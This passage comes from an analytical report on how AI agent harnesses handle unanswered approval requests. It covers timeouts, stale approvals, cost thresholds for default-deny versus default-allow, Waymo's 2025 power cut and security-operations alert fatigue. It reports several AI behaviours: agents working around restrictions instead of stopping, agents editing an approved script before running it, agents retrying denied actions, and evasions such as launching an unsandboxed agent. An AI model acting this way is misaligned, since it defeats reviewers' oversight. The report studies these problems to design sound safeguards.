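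Logs should also give expired requests their own status, separate from rejection. Cloudflare's sample audit table accepts only "approved" and "rejected", so it can't record that a request expired. For actions where regulations require a recorded human decision, HiveMQ recommends rejecting on timeout, arguing that the record then "covers the decision either way". That is wrong if the record doesn't show that a timer caused the rejection, since an auditor would conclude that a person had considered the request. AWS recommends recording when the software notified the reviewer, when the answer came, who gave it, and whether the request was escalated, which is enough to reconstruct most of what happened.

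### When the approval no longer fits the action

A late answer may arrive after the software has already settled the request. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a Cursor user describes a question panel that stayed open after its timeout and still accepted answers. Submitting one only left the session stuck until the user pressed Stop. It would be worse if the software applied the late answer to whatever request was open at the time, so that a "yes" to fetching a web page approved a deletion. Temporal's sample avoids this by comparing the identifier in each answer with that of the pending request and ignoring any answer that doesn't match. The time limit also has to survive a crash, as it does in Temporal's software, because a timer that restarted after every crash might never run out.

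If the request is still open when the reviewer answers, the answer counts, but the facts may have changed in the meantime. *Beyond Approved Actions* proposes tying an approval to the state of the task, which requires the harness to have a record of the facts the reviewer relied on. For `orders_2023`, the harness could store "no program has read this table for 90 days" with the request, repeat the check just before deleting the table, and send a new request if the result has changed. This works only for facts that software can look up, so it would not help if the reviewer approved because a colleague had said the table was obsolete. The only protection in such cases is a short expiry time, and the facts can still change before it passes.

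The action that runs can also differ from the one the reviewer approved. Suppose the reviewer allows an agent to run a script called `cleanup.sh`, and the agent edits the script before running it. A harness that compares only the text of the command won't detect the change, because the command is the same. OpenClaw saves the exact command, the folder it runs in and, where it can, the identity of the script file. If the file changes after approval, OpenClaw refuses to run it. If OpenClaw can't identify a single file that the command depends on, it won't run the command based on an approval. OpenClaw describes this protection as best-effort, since a script can load other files that the software doesn't track. The same problem arises with databases. After a reviewer approves deleting the table `orders_2023`, someone could replace it with a new table of the same name before the deletion runs.

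Resuming a program after an approval can cause duplicate execution. Suppose a program emails the finance team, asks for permission to delete a database table, and shuts down while it waits. If it restarts from the beginning after the approval, the finance team gets a second email. If the first step were a payment instead, the company would pay twice. Cloudflare's runtime for agent-written code also restarts from the beginning, but it keeps a log of every completed call. On the second pass, it uses the logged results instead of repeating those calls, then runs the approved call and continues.

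A program that crashes after making a payment but before logging it can still pay twice when it resumes. To prevent this, the program has to send a unique reference with each payment, and the bank has to reject any reference it has already received. Resuming can also restart work that a person stopped. One Anthropic release note lists a fix for background sessions that restarted after a stall and repeated a turn the user had cancelled.

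### What agents do after a refusal

An agent normally keeps working after a refusal, so Anthropic advises developers to include the reason in the denial message. In Codex's automatic review mode, OpenAI's software instructs the agent to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, the automated reviewer refused seven of the 720 actions sent to it. The agent continued in a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Seven cases are too few to establish how often agents respond well, particularly since OpenAI chose them as an illustration.

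In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of those cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The report doesn't show how often agents evade a reviewer's refusal, because restrictions can take other forms. But since a model can respond to an obstacle by looking for a way around it, it is unsafe to assume that an agent will give up on an action after a reviewer refuses it.

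A simple ban on retrying would cause problems because the reviewer sometimes wants the agent to try again in a different form. For example, Claude Code's classifier blocks a command to delete a whole folder if the folder is named only through a variable that the classifier can't resolve. If Claude writes out the full path and tries again, the classifier can determine what the command would delete and no longer blocks it. Other attempts are plainly evasions. The classifier's rules forbid the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window to operate its controls, and from launching another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox.

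Repeated requests also weaken the safeguard when each attempt looks innocent. If a tired reviewer wrongly approves a harmful request 5% of the time, and an agent makes ten attempts that the reviewer judges independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40% ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). To prevent this, the Microsoft sample responds to one denial by denying every later approval request until the user enters a new prompt. It also limits the number of rounds of requests. But it counts silence as a denial, so if a user misses one trivial question, the agent can't do anything that needs approval until the user enters a new prompt.

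OpenAI's Codex stops the agent's current turn after repeated denials. A user who thinks a denial was mistaken can approve that exact action for one retry, but the approval does not cover similar actions later. In the automatic mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, approvals that users type into the conversation are similarly limited. Typing "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a codebase) is not enough, because the user must name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action.

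When that mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a scripted run has no user to ask, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working and can try other routes with nobody watching. Stopping the run there, as Codex does, seems safer. By then the agent has shown that it can't finish the job within its permissions, and a person will have to look at it later anyway.

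## Choosing between refusal and permission after silence

Whether it is better to refuse or allow an unanswered request by default depends on how likely the action is to be harmful, how bad it would be to allow a harmful action, and how bad it would be to block a harmless one.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the unanswered action is harmful, $H$ the cost if a harmful action runs, and $D$ the loss if the software blocks a good one. Going ahead costs $pH$ on average, and refusing costs $(1-p)D$. Refusal is therefore cheaper when $pH > (1-p)D$, which rearranges to

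$$p > \frac{D}{D+H}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold above which the chance of harm is high enough that the software should refuse. The dollar amounts below are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

| Unanswered action | $H$ | $D$ | Refuse if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email to a customer | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% |
| Clear out files that a backup can restore | 50 | 20 | 29% |
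| Stop a faulty production line | 10,000 | 200,000 | 95% |

A bad email might reveal another customer's prices, while delaying a good one until morning does little damage, so the software should refuse unless fewer than about one in 250 such emails would do harm. For the clean-up, a mistake means an hour of restoring files, so the software can go ahead even if the agent is wrong a quarter of the time. That assumes someone notices the mistake while the backup still exists. If nobody does, $H$ is much larger.

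$D$ is usually smaller than the full value of the action, because a person can still approve it later. For `orders_2023`, a night's delay might cost a dollar in storage, while losing a year of order records might cost 100,000 dollars. The threshold is then about one in 100,000, so refusal is the better choice on any realistic estimate of $p$.

### An emergency stop that needs an answer

With the production line, the dangerous default is refusal. The agent asks to stop the line because it has detected a possible fault. Stopping for a false alarm costs the company 10,000 dollars in lost output, while running the line with a real fault costs 200,000. Even if four in five alarms are false, stopping costs 8,000 dollars on average, compared with 40,000 for continuing.

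HiveMQ's documentation has a very similar case with the opposite default. In a sample configuration, an action called `emergency-line-stop` sends the reviewer a request marked critical, with a message that a measurement has failed its quality checks. The reviewer can approve the stop, continue production or send a technician first. If the reviewer doesn't answer within ten minutes, the software rejects the stop and the line keeps running.

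The reason seems to be that stopping a line is a high-impact action that nobody can easily undo. HiveMQ treats an action as effectively irreversible if another system acts on the result immediately, as with a command to a production line. This is a sensible way to estimate $H$, but it leaves out $D$. Doing nothing in this case produces faulty goods, which are also irreversible.

The sample's default would still suit some factories. If an abrupt stop ruined equipment and $H$ were a million dollars, the threshold would fall to about 17%. Failed quality checks also don't necessarily mean anyone is in danger. But people copy sample configurations, and an administrator who copies this one should work out both costs first.

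If the 200,000 dollars of losses build up evenly over an eight-hour night, the ten-minute wait costs about 4,200 dollars. That may be worth paying when a reviewer is nearby and could prevent a needless stop, but it gains nothing at three in the morning when nobody is there. A better design would have the agent stop the line at once and ask for permission to restart it. The agent could then safely treat silence as a refusal, at least until the cost of a needless stop had grown large enough to justify waking someone.

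### Estimating the chance of harm

The costs are often easier to estimate than $p$. For the email, the threshold is so low that a short record of good behaviour is weak evidence that $p$ is below it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of an agent's emails are harmful, the company would need to see about 750 harmless emails in a row, written in conditions similar to those of the next email.

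When $p$ is uncertain, the rule should use its average, which can be far from its most likely value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent is sound, in which case 0.1% of its emails are harmful, and a 10% chance that a recent update broke something, in which case 5% are. The average is about 0.6%, so the software should refuse, even though the agent is probably fine.

Requests that expire may also be harmful more often than those that get answered. Reviewers may put off whatever they can't quickly understand, and confusing requests are probably more likely than average to be harmful. If 0.4% of all requests are harmful and 20% of all requests expire, but 40% of the harmful ones do, then 0.8% of the expired requests are harmful. An estimate of $p$ from answered requests would then be too low. Sorting by risk has the opposite effect, since reviewers who always answer high-risk requests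 first leave only routine ones to expire.

An attacker can change $p$. Agents read web pages and emails, where hidden instructions might make them send hundreds of pointless requests. (A later section describes a simulation of this.) Suppose an attacker adds 450 requests an hour to the 150 that the 50 agents in the earlier example already send. The two reviewers can still answer only 120, or one in five. Under default-allow, a harmful request has about an 80% chance of running unreviewed. Under default-deny, an unanswered harmful request would expire without running, but so would 80% of the legitimate requests, up from 20%. The attacker can do damage under either rule, though blocked work is usually easier to recover from than a harmful action.

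Even when the estimate is right, the cheaper default can be expensive. In the example without an attacker, 30 requests expire every hour, or 240 in an eight-hour day. If all of them are emails like the one in the table and $p$ is 0.4%, default-allow sends about one harmful email a day, at a cost of 4,800 dollars. Default-deny blocks about 239 good ones, which also costs about 4,800 dollars because 0.4% is the break-even point. Adding a third reviewer at 50 dollars an hour would cost 400 dollars a day and leave fewer than 6% of requests waiting longer than five minutes. At these prices, answering the requests matters much more than which default is chosen.

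The rule also uses averages, which can obscure the risk of a single large loss. In the earlier example of a shared software upgrade, 40 requests expire together, and one mistake in the upgrade could make all of them harmful. At 5,000 dollars each, default-allow would lose 200,000 dollars within minutes. A company that can't absorb such a loss should refuse at a lower probability of harm than the formula gives. HiveMQ advises judging an action by the widest effect it can have, rather than its typical effect. This overstates the average cost but guards against such losses.

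### Arguments for each default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives what is still the standard argument for refusing by default. One of its eight design principles is "fail-safe defaults", which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a computer should deny access unless a rule specifically grants it. They argue that the designers of any large system will have thought too little about some of the objects they need to protect, so it is safer to deny access to those objects by default. They also argue that mistakes are easier to find this way, because a rule that wrongly refuses access soon gets noticed, whereas one that wrongly allows it may go unnoticed in normal use.

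The first argument applies well to agents, which often attempt things that nobody planned for. The second is weaker, because a person locked out of a computer in 1975 would complain to someone, while an agent refused at 2:15 a.m. may move on to its next task, and the run history may still show "Succeeded". People will notice wrong refusals quickly only if the harness reports them.

Saltzer and Schroeder do not treat refusal as always safe, since they count unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, alongside unauthorised reading and changing of data. They present their principles as warnings that a design may need another look. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out but not in, because being locked in during a fire is far worse than being kept out of a shop. By the same reasoning, an emergency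 stop should be allowed by default.

Another argument for refusal is that silence isn't consent. In an international report on AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) want people to relax approval requirements only as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Default-allow gives an agent more autonomy whenever its reviewer is away, even though the reviewer's absence is no evidence that the agent is reliable.

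People can consent in advance to an agent acting without a reply. If a manager decides that an agent may delete temporary files after five minutes without an objection, the manager has in effect written an allow-rule with a delay and is responsible for it. This argument seems right when a person has considered the case, but it is much less convincing when the permission comes from a default setting that nobody looked at.

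Supporters of default-allow can also point out that most approval requests are false alarms, so refusing them mainly blocks good work. People whose work keeps getting blocked may switch the requests off. Saltzer and Schroeder also recognised this danger, and another of their principles is that protection must be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely.

But if most requests are false alarms, it is better to ask less often than to allow whatever goes unanswered. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails for approval and two are harmful. Here $p$ is 0.2%, and the rule favours going ahead. The company then writes an allow-rule for 800 plainly safe emails, such as delivery confirmations. Both harmful emails are among the remaining 200, so $p$ rises to 1% and the rule favours refusal. As an organisation gets better at asking only about risky actions, default-allow becomes harder to justify,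 so a company that improves its allow-rules should recheck its timeout setting.

### Acting unless someone objects

With a veto window, the agent announces an action and takes it after a set time unless someone objects. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), whose ten-level scale of automation became a standard reference for engineers, puts this arrangement at level six. At level five, the computer acts only if a person approves. An approval request that is granted by default after silence looks like level five to the reviewer but works like level six, so a reviewer who doesn't know about the default may think that ignoring the request is safe.

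A veto window reduces the expected harm only if somebody uses it. If $v$ is the chance that a person stops a harmful action in time, going ahead costs $p(1-v)H$ on average, and the threshold becomes

$$\frac{D}{D+(1-v)H}$$

For the email, a 90% chance of a veto raises the threshold from 0.4% to 3.8%. Many more agents would then qualify, although the calculation leaves out the harm from the delay and from mistaken vetoes.

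After an unanswered request, however, $v$ is probably low. Someone who slept through a request at 2:10 will probably sleep through a notice at 2:15. With $v$ near zero, the threshold returns to 0.4%. A veto window therefore works better during staffed hours, as a replacement for approval requests. After a request has expired, a veto window helps only if the notice reaches someone else or the window stays open until morning.

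Aviation researchers have studied both arrangements, which they call management by consent (the automation waits for the pilot's approval) and management by exception (it acts unless the pilot intervenes). In a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control. They leaned towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less important. Preferring exception for less important tasks fits the cost rule, since $H$ is low for them. Preferring it under time pressure also makes sense if waiting is harmful, but it removes a check when mistakes are likely.

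Consent doesn't guarantee a good check either. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had conflicting goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the problem and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were particularly likely to miss problems in how the automation carried out the instruction, and most likely to miss them when it did more than they expected.

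*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits for the approach, on the assumption that the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to meet those limits. Pilots often don't check, because they have no reason to expect the deletion. Similarly, a reviewer might approve deleting one database table without knowing that the database will also delete every record linked to it.

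Olson and Sarter tested only management by consent, so their results don't show whether management by exception would have been safer. But they found that reviewers' answers can be less reliable than they seem. A company that lengthens its timeout to get more answers gains little if hurried reviewers miss the harmful requests.

Veto windows have a related weakness, which Olson illustrates with a 1999 simulator study. In one condition, software automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions into the aircraft's systems. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them, and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or tried to fix an autopilot that was working properly. A person who had no part in preparing an action needs time to understand it before deciding whether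 to stop it, and a 30-second window may be too short.

Experiments with people who supervise several simulated drones haven't settled which arrangement is better. In one experiment, consent gave better results than exception or manual control. In another, where one operator managed four drones on a tight schedule, exception did best on several measures, but operators using it showed signs of trusting the automation too much. Supervising several drones is more like supervising agents than flying one aircraft is. But the drones' tasks were much narrower than an agent's, so neither result is a strong reason to choose one arrangement for agents.

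### Smaller steps and holding states

Often the software can respond to silence with a third action that does little harm if it turns out to be wrong. Instead of deleting `orders_2023`, the agent could rename it. If the monthly billing job then fails, someone can restore the old name in seconds, and if nothing fails for two months, the case for deleting the table is stronger. Renaming doesn't free any storage, and a failed billing job is still a nuisance, but the worst outcome costs closer to 50 dollars than to 100,000. A person has to authorise the smaller step in advance, or the agent will have to request approval for that too.

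On the production line, the equivalent might be to keep running but divert the suspect goods to a separate area. This avoids both a needless stop and a delivery of faulty goods. It works only until the area is full, so the software still needs a rule for what to do then.

Diverting the goods is an example of a holding state, in which a system can wait without doing much damage. Standing still is only sometimes such a state, though engineers often assume it is. It usually is for an agent waiting for a reply to its request to delete a table, but for a car in the middle of a city it depends on where the car stops and how many others have stopped too.

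### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to cross. These approval requests have no timeout, so the cars wait until they get an answer.

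In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they had no notable problems with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Because that total includes stops for congestion and other ordinary reasons, it is an upper limit on the number caused by unanswered requests.

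According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. A small fleet would have sent only a few requests at a time, but the December power cut made a large fleet send them at once. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the result an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

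Much of the harm fell on other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold.

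SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. At least one incident probably had nothing to do with slow answers. A Waymo car got in the way of a fire crew at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. The ambulance's delay fits the timing of the surge better, but the city's records don't establish that the car in its way was waiting for an answer.

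For a single car, the cost rule strongly favours waiting. If a crash would cost ten million dollars and a delayed car costs 20 dollars, the car should wait unless the chance of a crash is below one in 500,000. That threshold no longer holds when many cars wait in the same streets. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology and law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so one car might have to move before another could. If a stationary car holds up an ambulance and the cost of delay, $D$, rises to 100,000 dollars, the threshold rises to about 1%, which is 5,000 times higher. No individual car could calculate this cost from its own request, because it depended on what the other cars were doing.

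Whether the cars should have crossed without an answer depends on how often a remote worker would have told a car to stay put, and Waymo doesn't report that in either of its accounts. Waymo does point out that, without an expert's review of each stop, nobody can be certain that a car needed the help it got. Some of the requests may therefore have been unnecessary, but that doesn't show that every unanswered crossing would have been safe.

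Pulling over would have been a better holding state than standing at an intersection. When Waymo suspended its service, it told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. A car could pull over automatically after a few minutes of silence if it had room. A car at the front of a queue of traffic may not have room, so it would have to choose a place to wait before reaching the intersection. Even the suspension took time to help, as the largest number of incident reports came between six and eight in the evening, after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

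Escalation through Waymo's hotline also failed. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests. Emergency workers therefore couldn't quickly get help with a blocked street when they most needed it. In a smaller incident earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

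Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should help it react sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that its cars ask for confirmation less often there. That should keep the queue shorter and the streets clearer, but the cars will also make more crossings on their own judgement during a blackout, when, as Waymo notes, other drivers may behave erratically.

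## Evidence from security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack, mostly by working through a queue of automatic alerts. These teams had more alerts than they could read long before companies used agents. Nearly all of the alerts are harmless, as are most approval requests, so the teams' experience is useful evidence about what happens to the few that matter.

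### From detection to closure

An alert begins when activity matches a detection rule, such as one that flags logins from a new country. Software gathers the alerts in one place, along with records of other activity. An analyst then does triage, deciding whether an alert deserves a closer look. If it does, someone investigates, for example by checking which programs were running on the machine and whether the activity is continuing. The team closes the alert once it has dealt with the attack or decided there wasn't one.

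Software filters out almost all logged activity before an analyst sees it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), the record of a 2014 hearing, includes figures from John Mulligan, then chief financial officer of the American retailer Target. Target's systems logged more than a billion activities on an average day. Software reduced these to a few hundred events for analysts, who opened dozens of cases a day.

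### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts if attacks are rare. Suppose one event in 10,000 is part of an attack, and the detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. In a million events, there are 100 attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, about 1%, are real.

In general, if $b$ is the share of events that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

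$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

Catching every attack would hardly change the result, because the false alerts come from harmless events. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises the share of alerts that are real attacks to 9%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises the share to about half. An analyst who opens an alert therefore has an even chance of finding an attack only when the false alarm rate is about as low as the rate of attacks. The same arithmetic applies to a rule that decides when an agent must ask for permission. If harmful actions are rare, a rule that catches nearly all of them can still produce requests that should nearly always be approved.

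Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, describe a week in which one of several monitoring tools on a real company's network raised 15,060 alerts, all from six rules. The only attack they mention in that week was one they had simulated.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

The best-known figure for false alerts comes from one analyst, who said that 99% of their centre's alarms were false positives "but we still have to look at them". The analyst was one of 21 people from seven centres interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which also surveyed 20 security practitioners. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in every 200. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number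 of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming.

In interviews, analysts distinguished false alarms, where the tool was wrong, from "benign triggers", where it correctly detected activity that the organisation had a good reason for. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. In one example, a detection rule searched for "drop table", a database command that attackers sometimes slip into web forms to delete data. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, so every sale set off an alert. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

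Many unnecessary approval requests are probably benign triggers too. A harness that asks before deleting `orders_2023` has correctly recognised a deletion, and a better detector would still flag it. The harness or the reviewer needs to know what the table is for to tell that the deletion is harmless. Analysts often lack this kind of knowledge. In one centre, they noticed a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team, who sat next to them but did not know what it was either. The traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

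The definition of a false positive may also explain why researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Alahmadi and colleagues report that *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant issue. Analysts who don't blame the tool for an alert triggered by benign activity may not count it as a false positive, even though they still have to read it.

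Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior managers, and most of the seven centres were in Britain, so the sample may not be typical. They recorded what people said about their work but did not measure how many attacks the analysts missed. The study is good evidence that checking alerts is tedious and depends on local knowledge, but much weaker evidence that analysts become worse at spotting attacks as false alerts increase.

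### How many alerts nobody investigates

Staffing figures suggest that analysts often can't read every alert thoroughly. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper from a security training organisation with a commercial sponsor, describes a mid-sized organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day. It would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each alert. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the most common size for a fully staffed centre is two to ten people. If ten analysts shared the 4,500 alerts in eight-hour shifts, they would have about 64 seconds for each. SANS also reports that two-thirds of teams can't keep pace.

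Independent figures for the share of alerts that nobody investigates seem to be scarce. Prophet Security's survey report, *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), puts the average at 28% and the median at 22%. The company sells AI tools for investigating alerts, so it benefits if the backlog looks large. In the survey, 60% of respondents also said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved important, because it involved a risk to customer data, system downtime or disruption to the business.

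The 60% of organisations that skipped an important alert may still have made sensible choices about what to skip. An organisation that leaves 28% of 4,500 daily alerts uninvestigated skips about 460,000 a year, and it would count towards the 60% if just one of them was important. The figure shows that skipped alerts sometimes matter, but not how often.

Prophet Security's figures on delay are more directly relevant to timeouts. Analysts took 55 minutes on average to pick up an alert, with a median of 23 minutes. A team that answered approval requests at that speed would let most of them expire under a five-minute timeout, even if it eventually read every one.

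### The Target breach

In late 2013, attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, although its security software had detected them. According to *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, the attackers entered Target's network on 12 November, apparently with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On 30 November they installed software to send card data out of the network. A detection system made by FireEye reportedly raised an urgent alert, and another when the attackers updated the software around midnight on 2 December.

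FireEye's product could delete malicious software automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. The stolen data flowed out for about two weeks, starting on 2 December. Target learned of the problem on 12 December, when the Justice Department called, and removed most of the malicious software three days later.

Target had in effect chosen default-allow, since software that its own detector had flagged kept running unless a person stepped in. Nobody did, and the breach went ahead. Alahmadi and colleagues note that this setup is common. Most centres avoid automatic responses because false alerts have made them distrust their tools and because a mistaken deletion could interrupt the business.

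The Target breach is weaker evidence of fatigue. The Senate staff wrote only that analysts could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system was raising alarms frequently, and they relied on press reports and outside analyses because Target's own investigation was unfinished. Mulligan testified that Target's analysts did evaluate some of the intruders' activity, while assessing hundreds of alerts a day. If he is right, the analysts responded to the alert but reached the wrong conclusion.

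Several other explanations fit the facts. The FireEye alert reportedly had the generic name "malware.binary", from which analysts could learn little about what was at stake. Alahmadi and colleagues write that a team in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Mulligan also told the senators that the teams responsible for data security reported to several different executives. Any of these could have caused the failure even in a centre with few alerts waiting. To attribute the failure to fatigue, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the same analysts had handled that month, how many were false, and whether the analysts had become quicker to dismiss them.

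### What overloaded centres do

A team that can't read every alert must choose which to skip. It can write suppression rules, which stop the software from raising certain alerts, much as an allow-rule stops an agent from asking for approval. It can read only alerts above a chosen severity, or check a random sample of the rest. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, lists blanket suppression, skimming by severity and too much trust in the tools' severity scores as common ways of coping. It warns that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

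Severity is a mediocre guide to which alerts are real. Uetz and colleagues tested ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets from one company network and four test environments. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one, so a random order would score 0.5. Ranking by severity scored 0.72 on average, and its scores varied widely between datasets.

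A combination of five signals scored 0.92. The signals were the alert's severity, how many alerts the same machine or user had recently set off, how many different rules those alerts had matched, how rare the alert was, and whether it recurred on a regular schedule. For example, a crashing document reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be innocent, but together on one machine in one day they suggest a break-in. Approval software could also assess requests together, since an agent might ask for several permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination.

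Even with this large improvement, a typical real alert would still rank far down the queue. In a queue with 15,000 false alerts, about 4,200 of them would rank above a typical real alert at a score of 0.72, and about 1,200 at 0.92. A team that reads only the top 500 alerts would still miss many real ones.

Sampling is better for checking a cut-off than for catching attacks. If analysts read a random tenth of the alerts below the cut-off, they have a 10% chance of seeing an attack that sets off one alert, and a 41% chance if it sets off five. The sample can reveal that the cut-off is too high, but finding no attacks is only mildly reassuring. If a random sample of 300 skipped alerts contains no attack, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all skipped alerts are real, which could still mean almost 100 real alerts in 10,000.

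### Tests of AI triage

Centres can also have a language model close alerts before any person reads them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that 79% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. If analysts use these tools informally, the centre may have no record of which alerts a model wrongly dismissed.

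Models are good at removing false alerts but less reliable at keeping real ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes two-day test runs in which a model read each alert along with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the employee's role and usual hours. The model cut false alerts from 32.7 a day to about three. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts for which it had been given evidence of an attack. Some attacks stayed visible because they had set off several alerts, but between 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks disappeared completely from the analysts' queue.

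*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found a similar weakness in existing methods. Of the five approaches tested, the one with the best overall score only asked a model for a verdict, and it missed 40.4% of attacks. A new system called AIDA missed 3.1% with access to the same evidence, so the way a system investigates seems to matter a great deal. However, AIDA's developers tested it in the same setting where they had studied the other approaches' failures, and it may do worse on another organisation's alerts. AIDA took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, or roughly 490 dollars a day for 4,500 alerts.

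Real queues also contain a far smaller share of attacks than the test data. In one subset of the AIDA tests, 54 of the 300 alerts (18%) were attacks. If the full test set had the same mix, the published accuracy figures imply that AIDA wrongly flagged about 1.2% of harmless alerts. At that rate, in a queue where one alert in 100 is an attack, slightly more than half of the alerts AIDA passed on would be false. That would still be a large improvement for analysts over the unfiltered queue.

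A high accuracy score can hide the same problem. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.1% on 35 alerts, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 89%. Only five of the alerts were real attacks, and each model missed one. A program that closed every alert unread would have scored 86%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but accuracy would still be the wrong measure because missing an attack usually does far more harm than reading a false alert.

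### How alerts differ from approval requests

An alert reports something that may already have happened, while an approval request comes before the action. If analysts ignore an alert, the activity continues, as the data theft at Target did. Ignoring an approval request has the same result only under default-allow, where the action goes ahead if no one responds. Findings about missed alerts therefore apply best to default-allow systems and to reviewers who approve requests without reading them.

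Reviewers of agent requests also face different pressure from analysts handling alerts. Dismissing an alert usually has no visible effect, and the analyst may never learn that the dismissal was a mistake. Ignoring a request can leave an agent stuck and a colleague waiting for its work, so a busy reviewer has a reason to answer quickly, and to approve, because approval lets the agent continue. Analysts in centres that serve outside customers sometimes feel the opposite pressure, towards caution. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they pass on a lot of them to be safe.

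A late response to an alert is also more useful than a late response to an approval request. If Target's analysts had acted on the first FireEye alert three days late, the theft would have been under way for about a day, and they could have prevented most of the remaining two weeks of it. If a reviewer refuses the deletion of `orders_2023` three days after it ran under default-allow, they can only ask someone to look for a backup.

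## Evidence from hospital alarms

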